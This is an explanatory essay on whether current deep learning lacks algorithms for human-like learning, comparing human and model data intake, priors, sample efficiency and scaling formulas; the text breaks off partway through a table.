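# Is deep learning missing the algorithms for human-like learning, and would they look exotic?

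## The question, the three answers, and the terms needed

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a network of simple numerical units learns from examples. A training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units to improve the network's outputs. Every leading AI system of 2026 uses deep learning, including the large language models behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. These systems prove hard theorems and write complicated software, but they acquire their abilities very differently from people. A person picks up a new skill from modest experience and keeps improving while using it, whereas a language model trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and then mostly stops changing. Researchers and forecasters disagree about whether closing this gap would take more of the same training, a few familiar additions, or a kind of learning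 algorithm that nobody has found yet.

The gap is odd because current models are so capable in other ways. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, from November 2026, the entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny light-up keyboard into a game console. He knew of no public instructions for this. The model read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to read its knob and joystick, and wrote six playable games on the first try. Mollick calls the model "almost" an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He notes that this definition leaves out most actual jobs.

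The trouble shows up in workplace tasks. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gives AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools, 120 tasks from 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels, and an agent has to pass one before it can attempt the next. Later levels build on things the agent should have learned earlier, such as a user's preferences or a pitfall to avoid. The best system, Claude Opus 5 running inside Anthropic's Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks, even with feedback after a failed submission and a chance to revise. Opus 5 is older than Fable 5.2, so the best score may well be higher now. The weakness matters to employers because much of what they pay for is what a person learns after starting the job. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cites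 the common remark that new employees take six months or more to become net productive.

### Training, release and use

A language model processes text as tokens, which are chunks of a few characters, often a word or part of one. The model is a very long calculation containing hundreds of billions or more adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The weights store everything the model learns in training.

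Training begins with pretraining. The network receives a stretch of text, x₁ to xₜ₋₁, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The procedure then compares this with the token that did come next, xₜ, and gives the network the penalty

−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

The penalty is close to zero if the network gave the right token a high probability, and large if the probability was low. An algorithm called backpropagation works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the penalty, and gradient descent then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces it. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens.

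They follow it with training on narrower goals. Some of this uses human ratings of the model's answers. The big recent addition is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model attempts tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems and coding puzzles, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), describes RLVR as the standard new stage of 2025. Models trained this way began to break problems into intermediate steps on their own. In another essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that RLVR takes hundreds to thousands of attempts per task, where a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. If the model never reaches a correct solution, there is no success to reinforce, so companies buy worked examples from human experts in many fields.

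Then the developer freezes the weights and releases the model. Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* explains that nothing the model encounters after that becomes part of it, including documents and the preferences users ask it to remember.

A released model can still adapt to the material in its context window, which is what it can take in at one time, including instructions, the conversation so far, documents and the output of tools. It will often use an unfamiliar notation correctly after seeing one example there. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's weights. The adaptation is lost when the session ends, unless the software around the model (its harness) saves notes and feeds them back in next time.

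*Continual Learning Exam* puts both routes into one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for everything the system keeps outside them (such as notes and saved procedures), e for the available experience, and U for the rule that turns experience into an update. In the exam, θ never changes, so all the learning has to happen in s. Patel thinks this is a poor match for people, who compress what they learn at work into the same brain that holds the rest of what they know.

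### Sample efficiency, generalisation and continual learning

People who complain that AI does not learn as humans do may have different failings in mind. Sample efficiency is how little data or real experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Generalisation means performing well on cases unlike those in training. Continual learning means learning new things over a long period without losing earlier skills. The classic obstacle to it in neural networks is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when training on something new overwrites the weights that held them. Online learning means updating on each experience as it arrives, while acting, whether or not the learner retains what it learned.

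Suppose a firm uses an AI assistant to process invoices, and someone corrects one of its mistakes. If the assistant then handles the rest of that afternoon's invoices correctly, it has learned from a single example, which is excellent sample efficiency. If it makes the same mistake the next morning, it lacks continual learning. A rival product might have continual learning but poor sample efficiency, updating its weights every night without losing any skills, yet needing ten thousand corrections to stop making the mistake. Either product could also fail to generalise, for example by mishandling its first invoice from a country with unfamiliar tax rules.

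Something like the rival product already exists. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* reports that Cursor Tab, a feature that suggests edits to programmers, learns online from more than 400 million requests a day. All of those requests serve one narrow objective, which is to suggest edits that programmers accept. Patel knows of no deployed model that uses this method to learn different things for different users, because one user's sessions supply too little data.

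GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, has nearly the opposite profile. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports its results on a set of small turn-based games without instructions, where players have to discover both the rules and the goal. Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. That is fast learning, although the games have fixed rules and closed goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that the result amounts to AGI. Astra's best score was 99.9% when the software preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories, but 62.7% when it could keep only the notes it chose to write. Its weights did not change during the games in either setup.

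It is also easy to mistake a high score for learning. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) argues that unless the tasks in a series share some hidden structure that a system can discover as it goes, a stronger model may score higher without having learned anything along the way. The research organisation Epoch AI reports an example in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026). Models played the same opening segment of Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game, up to 30 times and took notes. Newer models outscored older ones, but they did so from the start, and repeated play added almost nothing.

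That finding has not held up for newer models. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* now isolates learning by comparing a model's scores in two games played after eight practice games with its scores in two games played without practice. At the time of an outside audit in July, the difference was indistinguishable from zero, or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was gaining five objectives out of a possible 21 from practice in one setting, and other leading models were gaining two or three. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, Epoch has seen average scores above the median human's. At least in this game, leading systems now improve somewhat with practice by using notes and summaries, while their weights stay frozen.

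The 47.7% on *Continual Learning Exam* also needs careful interpretation, since an agent can fail an assignment because it did not retain something or because the work was beyond it from the start. A failure locks the rest of the ladder, so an agent that fails one hard early assignment also loses every later one. The figure is good evidence that these systems struggle with long sequences of professional work, but weaker evidence about how much of the struggle comes from poor learning.

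### What might be missing

*Brains and backprop*, a 2018 essay, called this dispute "the secret sauce question" and offered two possibilities: human-level AI needs either entirely new learning algorithms or much better versions of deep learning and its hardware. The essay suggested that neuroscience might settle the matter, because if evolution could have given the brain backpropagation but gave it something else, another remarkable algorithm probably exists. Nobody has yet established what learning rule the brain uses. The two possibilities have since become three, because many of the ideas that researchers now want to add to language models are neither plain scaling nor a replacement for deep learning.

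One answer is that scale and better training will be enough. Patel doubts this but states it fairly, as the bet the leading labs are making. On this view, a model trained on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of simulated environments will acquire a general skill of making headway on unfamiliar problems. Poor sample efficiency during training then hardly matters, since the developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. The model still has to learn quickly within a session, but models have been getting better at that. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench*, a July 2026 benchmark, found that the speed at which agents learn from an environment roughly doubles every three months across generations of frontier models. A model might also never need to update its weights on the job, if a context window could one day hold the equivalent of an employee's first six months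 of experience. Patel's main worry is that RLVR works best where a model can retry the same situation thousands of times, which is impossible with an election or a court case.

Samuel Knoche, writing by June 2026, argues instead that a few familiar ingredients are missing. An ingredient here is an algorithmic idea that today's leading AI systems lack or that does not yet work in them at scale. Knoche attributes most of the apparent gap to unfair comparisons, such as setting a person with years of experience against a network that starts from nothing, and to the small size of many networks next to a brain. His main candidate for closing the rest is model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a world model, a predictor of what will happen next and of what would follow from an action, and then plans or practises inside it. Research systems already do this in games, but nobody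 has made it work across the range of subjects that a language model covers. Knoche expects such additions to need extra computing, because they mostly get more out of each real experience by doing more calculation on it. He does not expect them to look "too exotic", meaning too far from current deep-learning methods, though he allows that he may be failing to imagine the alternatives.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, thinks that a different kind of algorithm is missing. He agrees that it is unfair to count only a person's hours of practice at a task and ignore the years that came before. But he argues that no general learning algorithm today could master a practical skill in a few dozen hours, even after the equivalent of a childhood spent exploring, reading and watching videos. If one could, he says, companies would be using it in place of their much more laborious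 methods. A defender of familiar ingredients can answer that researchers may nearly have the right algorithm, and that it may simply need a network too large to be practical. Byrnes rejects that and expects the missing algorithm to need little computing power, perhaps only a single gaming processor.

Yarrow Bouchard also thinks something fundamental is missing, and concludes that human-level AI is far off. Bouchard defines general intelligence as the ability to learn quickly from very little new data, and argues that a huge stock of slowly acquired skills is no substitute. Bouchard also wrote in late 2025 that no language model had ever produced a correct and novel idea in any scientific field, which is plainly no longer true, but the argument about learning speed doesn't depend on that claim. Byrnes has said that his position and Bouchard's are compatible, and on the algorithm itself they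 are. How long the algorithm takes to discover is a separate question from how much computing it needs afterwards, so an algorithm that is decades away could still need little computing.

Some prominent critics of scaling are hard to place because their proposals could count as familiar or new, depending on where one draws the line. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, saying that scaling language models will not by itself reach human-level AI. He proposes combining world models with reinforcement learning, which is close to Knoche's list, in an architecture that predicts abstract summaries of the world instead of words or pixels. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter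 of intelligence. Yet he thinks the ideas behind continual backprop, a variant of the standard training algorithm, can fix catastrophic forgetting.

Choosing between the answers requires first measuring the gap between human and machine learning, with the experience of both counted in the same way. The next step is to subtract what ordinary causes explain, such as the size of the network or the learner's prior, which is what it knows or assumes before it meets a task. Only the remainder needs a missing ingredient to explain it, and each candidate has to be tested against that remainder. If a candidate passes, the computing power it needs affects who could build it. It also matters how unfamiliar the candidate is, because an extra training stage is easier to find and adopt than a method unlike anything now in use. A forecast has to wait for all of these estimates, since an error in any of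 them would affect the predicted date.

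## Comparing how much data people and machines learn from

Whether machines learn from more data than people, and by how much, depends almost entirely on what counts as data. If we count only words, a leading language model learns from up to half a million times as much data as a person. But a twelve-year-old has taken in more data than the model if we include everything that travels down the optic nerve.

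### Counting words

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. With sixteen waking hours a day, that gives

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words

by adulthood, or about 200 million tokens in his round figure. (A word is usually slightly more than one token, which makes no difference at this scale.) Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times the human figure and a hundred trillion is 500,000 times, which is why Patel calls the difference close to a million-fold.

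The human figure in this calculation holds up well. For *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) recorded 15 American families at home for 12 to 14 hours a day, over roughly the first 1,000 days of a child's life. In the eight children's recordings analysed so far, the speech around each child came to between 6 and 27 million words. Patel's rate would give about 32 million over 1,000 days, which is a bit high for a toddler, although some of the recordings covered a much shorter period and the microphones missed anything said outside the home. Other estimates differ mainly in which people and which models they compare. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) estimates that a child needs fewer than 100 million words and a typical language model needs a thousand to ten thousand times more. Frank (2023), a cognitive scientist at Stanford, gives a factor of up to 100,000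 for children and at least 1,000 for even the most literate adults.

Comparing how many words people and models learn from overstates how inefficient the models are. Sample efficiency depends on how much data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, and people and models end up with different skills. A developer who trains a model on 40 trillion tokens also wants it to learn contract law, protein chemistry and dozens of languages. Teaching it only what a twelve-year-old knows would take less text, but how much less can't be worked out from the word counts alone.

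### Counting the senses

Knoche objects that words are the wrong unit for measuring how much data a child learns from. A child who hears "zebra" while someone points at a striped, horse-shaped animal already knows about animals, stripes and pointing, largely from years of looking and touching, and only has to attach a label. A model that trains only on text has to reconstruct the same concept from the words that appear around "zebra".

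The best-known attempt to put a number on this comes from Yann LeCun's lecture slides of 2024, as Knoche reports them. LeCun took two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second, over the 16,000 hours that a child is awake before the age of four:

2 × 10⁶ × 10 × 16,000 × 3,600 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes.

A text corpus of 10¹³ tokens, at two bytes each, contains 2 × 10¹³ bytes. The four-year-old has taken in 57 times as much data, and under the same assumptions a twelve-year-old has taken in about 170 times as much.

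Knoche thinks that this is much too high. Measurements on guinea-pig retinas suggest about 10 bits a second for each fibre, where LeCun had 10 bytes, or 80 bits. A person's two eyes also see mostly the same scene, so Knoche multiplies one eye's output by 1.2 instead of 2. Over roughly 2 × 10⁸ waking seconds before age twelve, that leaves

10⁶ × 10 × 1.2 × 2 × 10⁸ = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits.

For the text he uses a larger, more current corpus of 4 × 10¹³ tokens. Because much of any text is predictable from what came before, he assumes that each character carries only about one bit of information, or four bits per token. The corpus then holds 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, and the child's eyes have supplied 15 times as much.

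| What is counted | Person | Model | Who gets more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, to adulthood (Patel) | about 200 million | tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens | model, by 50,000 times or more |
| All senses, to adulthood (Patel) | tens to hundreds of billions of tokens | the same | model, by roughly 1,000 times |
| Vision to age 12 on LeCun's assumptions, against his text corpus | 3.45 petabytes | 20 terabytes | person, by 170 times |
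| The same vision, against a 2026 corpus as stored | 3.45 petabytes | 80 terabytes | person, by 43 times |
| Vision as corrected by Knoche, against a 2026 corpus as stored | 300 terabytes | 80 terabytes | person, by 4 times |
| The same vision, against the information in that corpus | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits | person, by 15 times |

The factor of 15 is less certain than it looks, because Knoche counts text after removing everything predictable but counts vision after only the compression that the retina performs. A child who spends an afternoon in one kitchen sees the same kitchen over and over. Knoche acknowledges that his figure still includes this longer-term repetition, and removing it could lower the ratio a lot, perhaps below one. Patel's estimate of sensory data is far lower, though he doesn't show how he got it. At four bits per token, Knoche's figure for vision would equal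 600 trillion tokens, thousands of times Patel's total for all the senses. They presumably disagree about how much of what a person sees should be counted.

Byrnes's more basic objection is that people blind from birth, and people who are both deaf and blind, are about as capable as anyone else except at tasks that need a missing sense. Byrnes recalls, without having checked, that vision supplies more than 99% of sensory data. If abundant sensory data explained human intelligence, losing nearly all of it should greatly reduce intelligence. Patel makes the same argument and adds that deaf people who depend on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words.

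How much this changes the comparison depends on how much data the other senses supply. If Byrnes's 99% is right, a blind twelve-year-old has received less than 2.4 × 10¹³ bits, about a seventh of the information in the text corpus. Knoche guesses that sound, touch, balance and the sense of the body's position might together double the total, in which case the blind child has still received far more than the model. On either figure, a person can lose all visual data and keep general intelligence, so visual data can't be most of the explanation for it. Byrnes also points out that leading models now train on images as well as text. The table leaves those images out, and he guesses that they would add a great deal to the model's total.

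Experience still matters. Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language* stresses that children explore actively and keep creating new chances to learn, while most language models learn passively from text other people wrote. A blind toddler, for example, can choose to drop a spoon to hear it land. A few well-chosen experiences may teach more than hours of video, and counting bits would not capture that difference.

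### Whether imagined practice counts

Games raise a different problem because a program can generate its own experience. AlphaStar, the Google DeepMind system that reached Grandmaster rank at the strategy game StarCraft II, began by imitating 971,000 human games, or 18.5 years of play at about ten minutes a game. It then played against versions of itself. The AlphaStar paper gives no total for that stage, but Knoche calculates one from the technical details. Twelve training set-ups each generated about 25,000 steps a second for 44 days, and each step covered about 0.369 seconds of game time. That makes 4.2 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 13,300 years, which is some 2,000 times the waking life of a twelve-year-old. A person can become competitive in well under a year of play, although "competitive" is a lower standard than Grandmaster.

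Those were complete games in the real software. An agent with a world model can instead do much of its practice inside its own predictions, and some such agents now learn simple video games from about two hours of real play. Knoche treats this as a large gain in sample efficiency. Byrnes doesn't think it settles the comparison with people. He gives the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess and other board games through 40 million games against itself. If it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had played the other 39,999,900 inside a world model, he would find that interesting, but he would still consider the 40 million total an important fact about how the system learns.

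His reason is that imagined experience takes up time a person would otherwise spend on sensory experience. Someone playing chess in their head, or going over an embarrassing memory, is barely attending to anything else. Counting imagined experience therefore adds little to the human total, but it can multiply the machine's total many thousands of times.

People might make up for having less practice than machines by rehearsing unconsciously and very fast. To fit AlphaStar's practice into one year, this rehearsal would have to run about 13,000 times faster than the game. A commenter on Knoche's essay asked Byrnes whether unconscious rehearsal might run orders of magnitude faster than real interaction, and Byrnes replied that he doesn't find it plausible.

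A little rehearsal may still matter. Raviv and colleagues also trained a neural network on the speech recorded around each child, one day at a time and in order. At the end of each simulated day, they replayed a limited sample of earlier speech to the network, mostly from recent days. The method was inspired by what happens to memories during sleep. The network learned thousands of words, and they call the daily replay a key ingredient in matching the children's progress. They made the task easier in some ways. A speech synthesiser read out the transcripts, so the audio had no household noise, and they counted as a "word" any sequence of sounds that the network could reliably predict, whether or not it had a meaning. But a sleeping child could conceivably manage replay on this scale, though not on the scale of 13,300 years.

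Which count to use depends on the purpose. Byrnes agrees that a robotics company short of real data should count real experience. For deciding whether people learn by a different algorithm, Byrnes's own count is better. By that count, a system with a world model still needs practice, but it practices inside the computer, which takes computation. Knoche would accept much of this, but he and Byrnes disagree about whether the brain needs as much computation.

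### What people already know

A learner's starting point matters as much as the amount of practice. An adult playing a new video game already has decades of experience with ladders, keys and angry-looking creatures. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) tested how much of the human advantage comes from this knowledge by changing a game so that players could not use it.

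Forty people who were given no instructions finished a small platform game in just under a minute on average, using about 3,000 key presses. A second group of forty played the same game with unfamiliar textures in place of the recognisable pictures, and needed two minutes and 6,500 presses. A reinforcement learning agent needed about four million actions for either version.

The main experiment used a larger game in which the player has to fetch a key and take it to a door, past spikes and a hostile pink creature. The layout and the shortest route were the same in every version, and a new group of 120 people played each one. One version replaced the objects with plain coloured blocks, which hid what they were. Another replaced them with misleading pictures, such as ice cream for the spikes and fire for the ladders. A third added decoy blocks all over the platforms, so that players could not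 tell where the real objects were. A fourth filled the empty space with textures resembling the platforms and ladders, to hide which surfaces would hold the player up. A fifth went further by giving every platform and ladder a different look, so that players could not apply what they learned about one to the next. In a sixth, the ladders looked normal but took an odd sequence of key presses to climb.

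| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an odd key sequence | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textured space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
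| All the visual cues about objects hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

Rotating the screen so that things fell sideways raised the time to about three minutes, as did reversing the arrow keys. In the hardest version, people wandered almost at random and visited nine times as many positions as in the original. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay, and many players said that memorising the level was the only way to finish it. If the 20-minute average covers only the people who finished, it understates the difficulty.

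In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When plain blocks replaced the pictures, only 42 of the 120 players did, which shows that players had been using the pictures to work out that order.

The reinforcement learning agent played a smaller game, because the large one was beyond the methods of the time. It received an extra reward for curiosity, without which standard methods did not come close to finishing even the small game in ten million steps. Hiding the identity of objects, the objects themselves or the usable surfaces did not significantly affect the agent's performance. Making similar things look different roughly doubled the number of actions it needed. The researchers attributed this to its convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors across the image and so has a built-in assumption that things that look alike are alike. These results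 are averages over five successful training runs, so they somewhat overstate how well the agent did.

The experiment is strong evidence that prior knowledge accounts for a large part of human speed on a new game, but it doesn't show that prior knowledge accounts for all of it. In the small game, people pressed about 3,000 keys a minute. At that rate, they would press about 60,000 keys in 20 minutes, more than 60 times fewer than the agent's four million in a larger game. Better learning could explain the remaining gap, but so could knowledge that the experiment left in place, such as that things fall, that the left arrow moves a character left, and that games have goals. When the researchers built a version that also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they struggled badly with it themselves, even after playing an earlier version hundreds of times. Their agent is eight years old, and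 the comparison would come out differently with a current model that starts with rich knowledge of its own.

Strong priors can also hurt performance. In another small game, 30 people walked straight to a princess, which ended the game, and missed rewards hidden in the empty space. An agent moving at random collected almost four times as much reward.

Patel thinks the human genome is too small to account for people's priors, which are usually attributed to evolution. It has about three billion letters, which he counts as 3 gigabytes (at two bits a letter it would be less than one), whereas the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely supplied good settings and goals for learning, and that people still acquire detailed knowledge within their lifetimes. He adds that an educated person can learn another programming language without the hundred professors that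 a pretrained model in effect needs.

Dubey and colleagues found that the cues that mattered more to their players tended to be the ones babies acquire earlier. Babies have a notion of distinct objects by two months, group objects by similarity at three to five months, and quickly recognize particular objects only at 18 to 24 months. If children learn most of this, prior knowledge can explain why adults learn so fast, but we still need to explain how infants acquire that knowledge from very little data of any kind.

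### Models trained on a child's share of data

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition since 2023, addresses that puzzle by measuring how well language models learn from at most 10 million or 100 million words. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese this year. The standard test of grammar gives a model pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the keys are rusty" and "the keys is rusty", and checks whether the model assigns the correct one a higher probability.

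*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared the best entries with related work. The top model, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual human raters score close to 90%, or 96% when their answers are pooled. So on everyday grammar, a model can get most of the way to human accuracy with about as much text as a child gets, and a ratio of 50,000 is misleading. Models do worse on rarer constructions. A version of OpenAI's old GPT-2 design trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of the constructions that linguists argue about most, and it was barely above chance at forming questions. Training on 50 million words led to much the same failures with questions. Other small models were near chance on sentences like "Which report did you file without reading?"

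These word limits are also looser than they sound. Participants can bring their own text, and GPT-BERT took only a third of its words from the official corpus. Another third came from Cosmopedia, a collection of articles and stories written by a much larger language model, which contained some of what that model had learned. The first two contests also let a model go over its data any number of times, on the grounds that people keep learning from their memories. Bazin and colleagues reply that the organisers never justified that assumption. Since 2025 the limit has been ten passes, which still lets a model process a billion words, while a five-year-old with near-adult grammar has heard roughly 50 million. This is a smaller-scale version of the dispute over AlphaZero. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the competition also sets no limit on computing.

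Picking the better of two sentences is much easier than talking. Wilkins (2026), in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*, reports Frank's remark that toddlers begin to form sentences after 10 to 30 million words, whereas GPT-2 trained on 30 million is "a nonsense generator". Frank also pointed out in 2023 that a child who has heard little language can still learn the rules of a new board game at school, while models trained on human amounts of text show no such ability to learn from the input they are given.

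Text alone leaves out what a child sees. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained models on 863 hours of video, including the recorded speech, from cameras worn on the heads of babies and toddlers. They then tested how well the models matched words and sentences with pictures, a task where guessing scores 50%. Their two designs scored 53.6% and 50.5%, while models trained on huge collections of data from the web scored between 79% and 93%.

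The small amount of data was only part of the cause. When trained on a similar quantity of captioned photographs, the better design reached 66.5%. When Lin and colleagues randomly shuffled three quarters of the captions, the score fell to 61.2%, and when they shuffled all of them, it fell to chance. Captions describe their pictures, but parents talk about lunch, the weather and toys in another room, and the link between what was seen and what was said in the baby videos was close to random. Children learn words from this material, but current methods apparently can't.

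That is a real failure, though the study doesn't show that a baby would have succeeded with the same data. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026), which used nearly the same videos, estimates that the recordings amount to about three months of waking life. The children wearing the cameras had lived many more months than that. They could also reach for things, follow a parent's gaze and ask for more, which a model watching a recording can't do.

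Aw and colleagues got far more out of the material by training their network on a different task, which involved no language. The network is given one frame of video and a tenth of the next, a fraction of a second later, and must predict the rest. To do this well, it has to learn which things move together. The researchers can then test what it has learned by making a small change to the picture. For instance, if they shift one patch of a cup, the parts that the network moves with it should be the rest of the cup. The network was over 90% accurate at judging which of two points was farther away, and it scored close to 100% on most parts of a simple physics test, such as predicting what happens to an object when a hand removes its support. Training on 132 hours of video from a single child worked about as well on most tasks.

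In that study, Aw and colleagues also tested V-JEPA2, a rival video model. It did nearly perfectly on the physics test after its usual training on a much larger collection, but not after training on the baby videos. The data and the test were the same for both models, so the difference came from the training method. The scoring was lenient, since a prediction passed if it was closer to the true outcome than the starting picture was, and the test covers only fractions of a second. But the result suggests that part of the apparent gap between babies and machines came from the choice of training task, and the better task ran on an ordinary neural network with ordinary gradient descent. Nobody has yet shown that a change of training task has a similar effect on learning the meanings of words.

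### A checklist for a fair comparison

Anyone who meets a new claim that people learn some number of times faster than machines can check it against these points:

- Both learners should reach the same level on the same test. A comparison between a child's vocabulary and a model's entire training corpus fails here.
- The claim should state what each learner knew at the start. An adult belongs beside a pretrained model, and a randomly initialised network belongs beside a newborn, if anything.
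- The same kinds of input should count on both sides, including a model's images, in the same units and after the same compression.
- Real experience, repeated passes and simulated or imagined practice should appear as separate figures.
- The explanation should survive people who get much less of the input, such as those who are blind or deaf.
- It matters who prepared the data. Neat captions, expert solutions and text from a larger model all contain somebody else's learning.
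- The size of each learner and the computing it used should appear next to the data, since a larger network may need fewer examples to learn the same thing.

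## What larger networks and reused data can make up, with driving as the test

Larger networks generally need less data to reach a given level of performance, and Knoche thinks the brain's size partly explains why people need less data than machines. A brain has about 150 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Anthropic's Claude Mythos, one of the largest language models, is rumoured to have about 10 trillion parameters, so if a synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is about 15 times bigger. Knoche argues that because a lifetime limits how much data a brain can receive, evolution favoured more synapses despite the energy they use. AI developers have had plentiful text but expensive computing, which favours smaller networks trained on more data.

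### What size is worth under the Chinchilla formula

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results. Researchers call it the Chinchilla formula, after a model the team built using what it had learned:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the penalty −log p averaged over all tokens, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^a is the extra loss from a finite network, and B/D^b is the extra loss from finite data. The constants A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

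The team's published constants were off, because its fitting software stopped too early and the paper rounded the results. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read 240 of the training runs off a published chart and fitted the formula again:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Take a model with a trillion parameters (N = 10¹²) trained on 20 trillion tokens (D = 2 × 10¹³). The size term is 0.0323 and the data term is 0.0284, so the loss is 1.878. If N grows without limit, the size term vanishes, and the data term can rise to 0.0607 before the loss gets any worse. Solving

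2085.43/D^0.3658 = 0.0607

gives D ≈ 2.5 × 10¹². An infinitely large network would therefore need about an eighth of the data.

Starting from a different model changes little. If a developer has divided computing between size and data in the best way, unlimited size would cut the data needed by a factor of (1 + b/a)^(1/b), or about seven, at every scale. A brain-sized network of 150 trillion parameters would save less. It would need 2.5 times less data than a 10-trillion-parameter model trained on 40 trillion tokens. Nobody knows how many parameters a synapse is worth, but it hardly matters here, since even a network with infinitely many parameters would need only four times less data than that model.

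By Patel's count, a model trained on 20 trillion tokens gets 100,000 times as many words as a person does. Using one-eighth as much data would reduce that to about 12,500 times.

### Why the formula may mislead

The eightfold figure depends on which training runs are included in the fit. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because the formula fitted them badly. Including them raises the implied saving to about 19 times, while Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants imply about four times. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which the fitted value of A on the same Wikipedia text was 4.26 million with one selection of runs and 239 with another. The method of counting parameters seems to matter much less, since *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal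 Scaling* (2025) found that the main results hold under three different counts.

The brain is far outside the range of any of these runs. It has 150 trillion synapses for 200 million words, or 750,000 synapses per word.

Another weakness is that the formula adds the size term to the data term, which implies that extra data helps a small network as much as a huge one. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, checked this by training networks of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters with repeated passes over 100 to 400 million tokens. Extra data helped the larger networks more. Their replacement formula, in which size and data interact, had about a fifth of the Chinchilla formula's error on held-out results. *Skaling* (2026) tests another formula of this kind, which also mostly extrapolates better.

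The formula also describes ordinary training with a single pass over the text, and people may learn more from each example. It predicts text loss, which is a poor measure of skill. Knoche notes that in 2022 language models were already better than people at guessing the next word. A person never reaches a loss of 1.878, so the amount of text a brain would need to reach it doesn't show how much it needs to reason or drive.

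### Getting more from the same text

Developers had little reason to use text efficiently while new text was plentiful. That is changing because spending on pretraining computation grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows about 3%.

The simplest way to need less text is to train on the same text repeatedly. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) summarises the best-known result, from Muennighoff and colleagues (2023). They found that up to four passes over a corpus work almost as well as the same amount of fresh text, and that returns diminish rapidly after about 40 passes. Yang and colleagues found much the same on a larger scale, where training twice on 200 billion tokens produced nearly as good a model as training on 400 billion different tokens. Four passes can replace up to three quarters of the text, but they don't save any computation.

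Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how well a network could learn from 200 million tokens of web text if computing power were unlimited. That amount happens to match Patel's estimate of the words a person takes in by adulthood. With ordinary settings, a network of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million because it overfitted, memorising details of the training text that don't help with new text.

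They made larger networks useful again by increasing weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights toward zero during training and so discourages memorising. The best value for their largest networks was about 30 times the usual one. They also trained several networks from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. This ensemble eventually worked better than one network with the same total number of parameters.

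| Training on 200 million tokens | Lowest loss | Worth this much more data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings, with the best size and number of passes | 3.75 | baseline |
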